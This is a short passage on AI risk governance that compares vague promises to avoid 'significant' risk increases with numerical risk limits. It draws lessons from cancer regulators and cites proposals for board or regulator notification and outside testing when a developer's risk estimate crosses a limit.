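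A company that promises to prevent a "significant" increase in risk faces the same unknowns as one that sets a numerical limit, but outsiders have less to check. Cancer regulators have used uncertain numbers for decades by publishing their default assumptions and admitting which were policy choices. Their experience only partly supports using numbers for AI, because they usually had tumour counts to start from.

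An uncertain estimate seems a better reason to stop than to proceed. If a credible estimate exceeds the limit, the developer should have to explain why the estimate is wrong. If it falls below the limit, the developer should still have to pass capability tests and show that its safeguards work. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that crosses a risk limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have a veto, or commission deeper testing by outsiders. Kent, writing about the collider dispute, adds that people should agree on the limit before the experiment and that the debate should include experts with no stake in the result.
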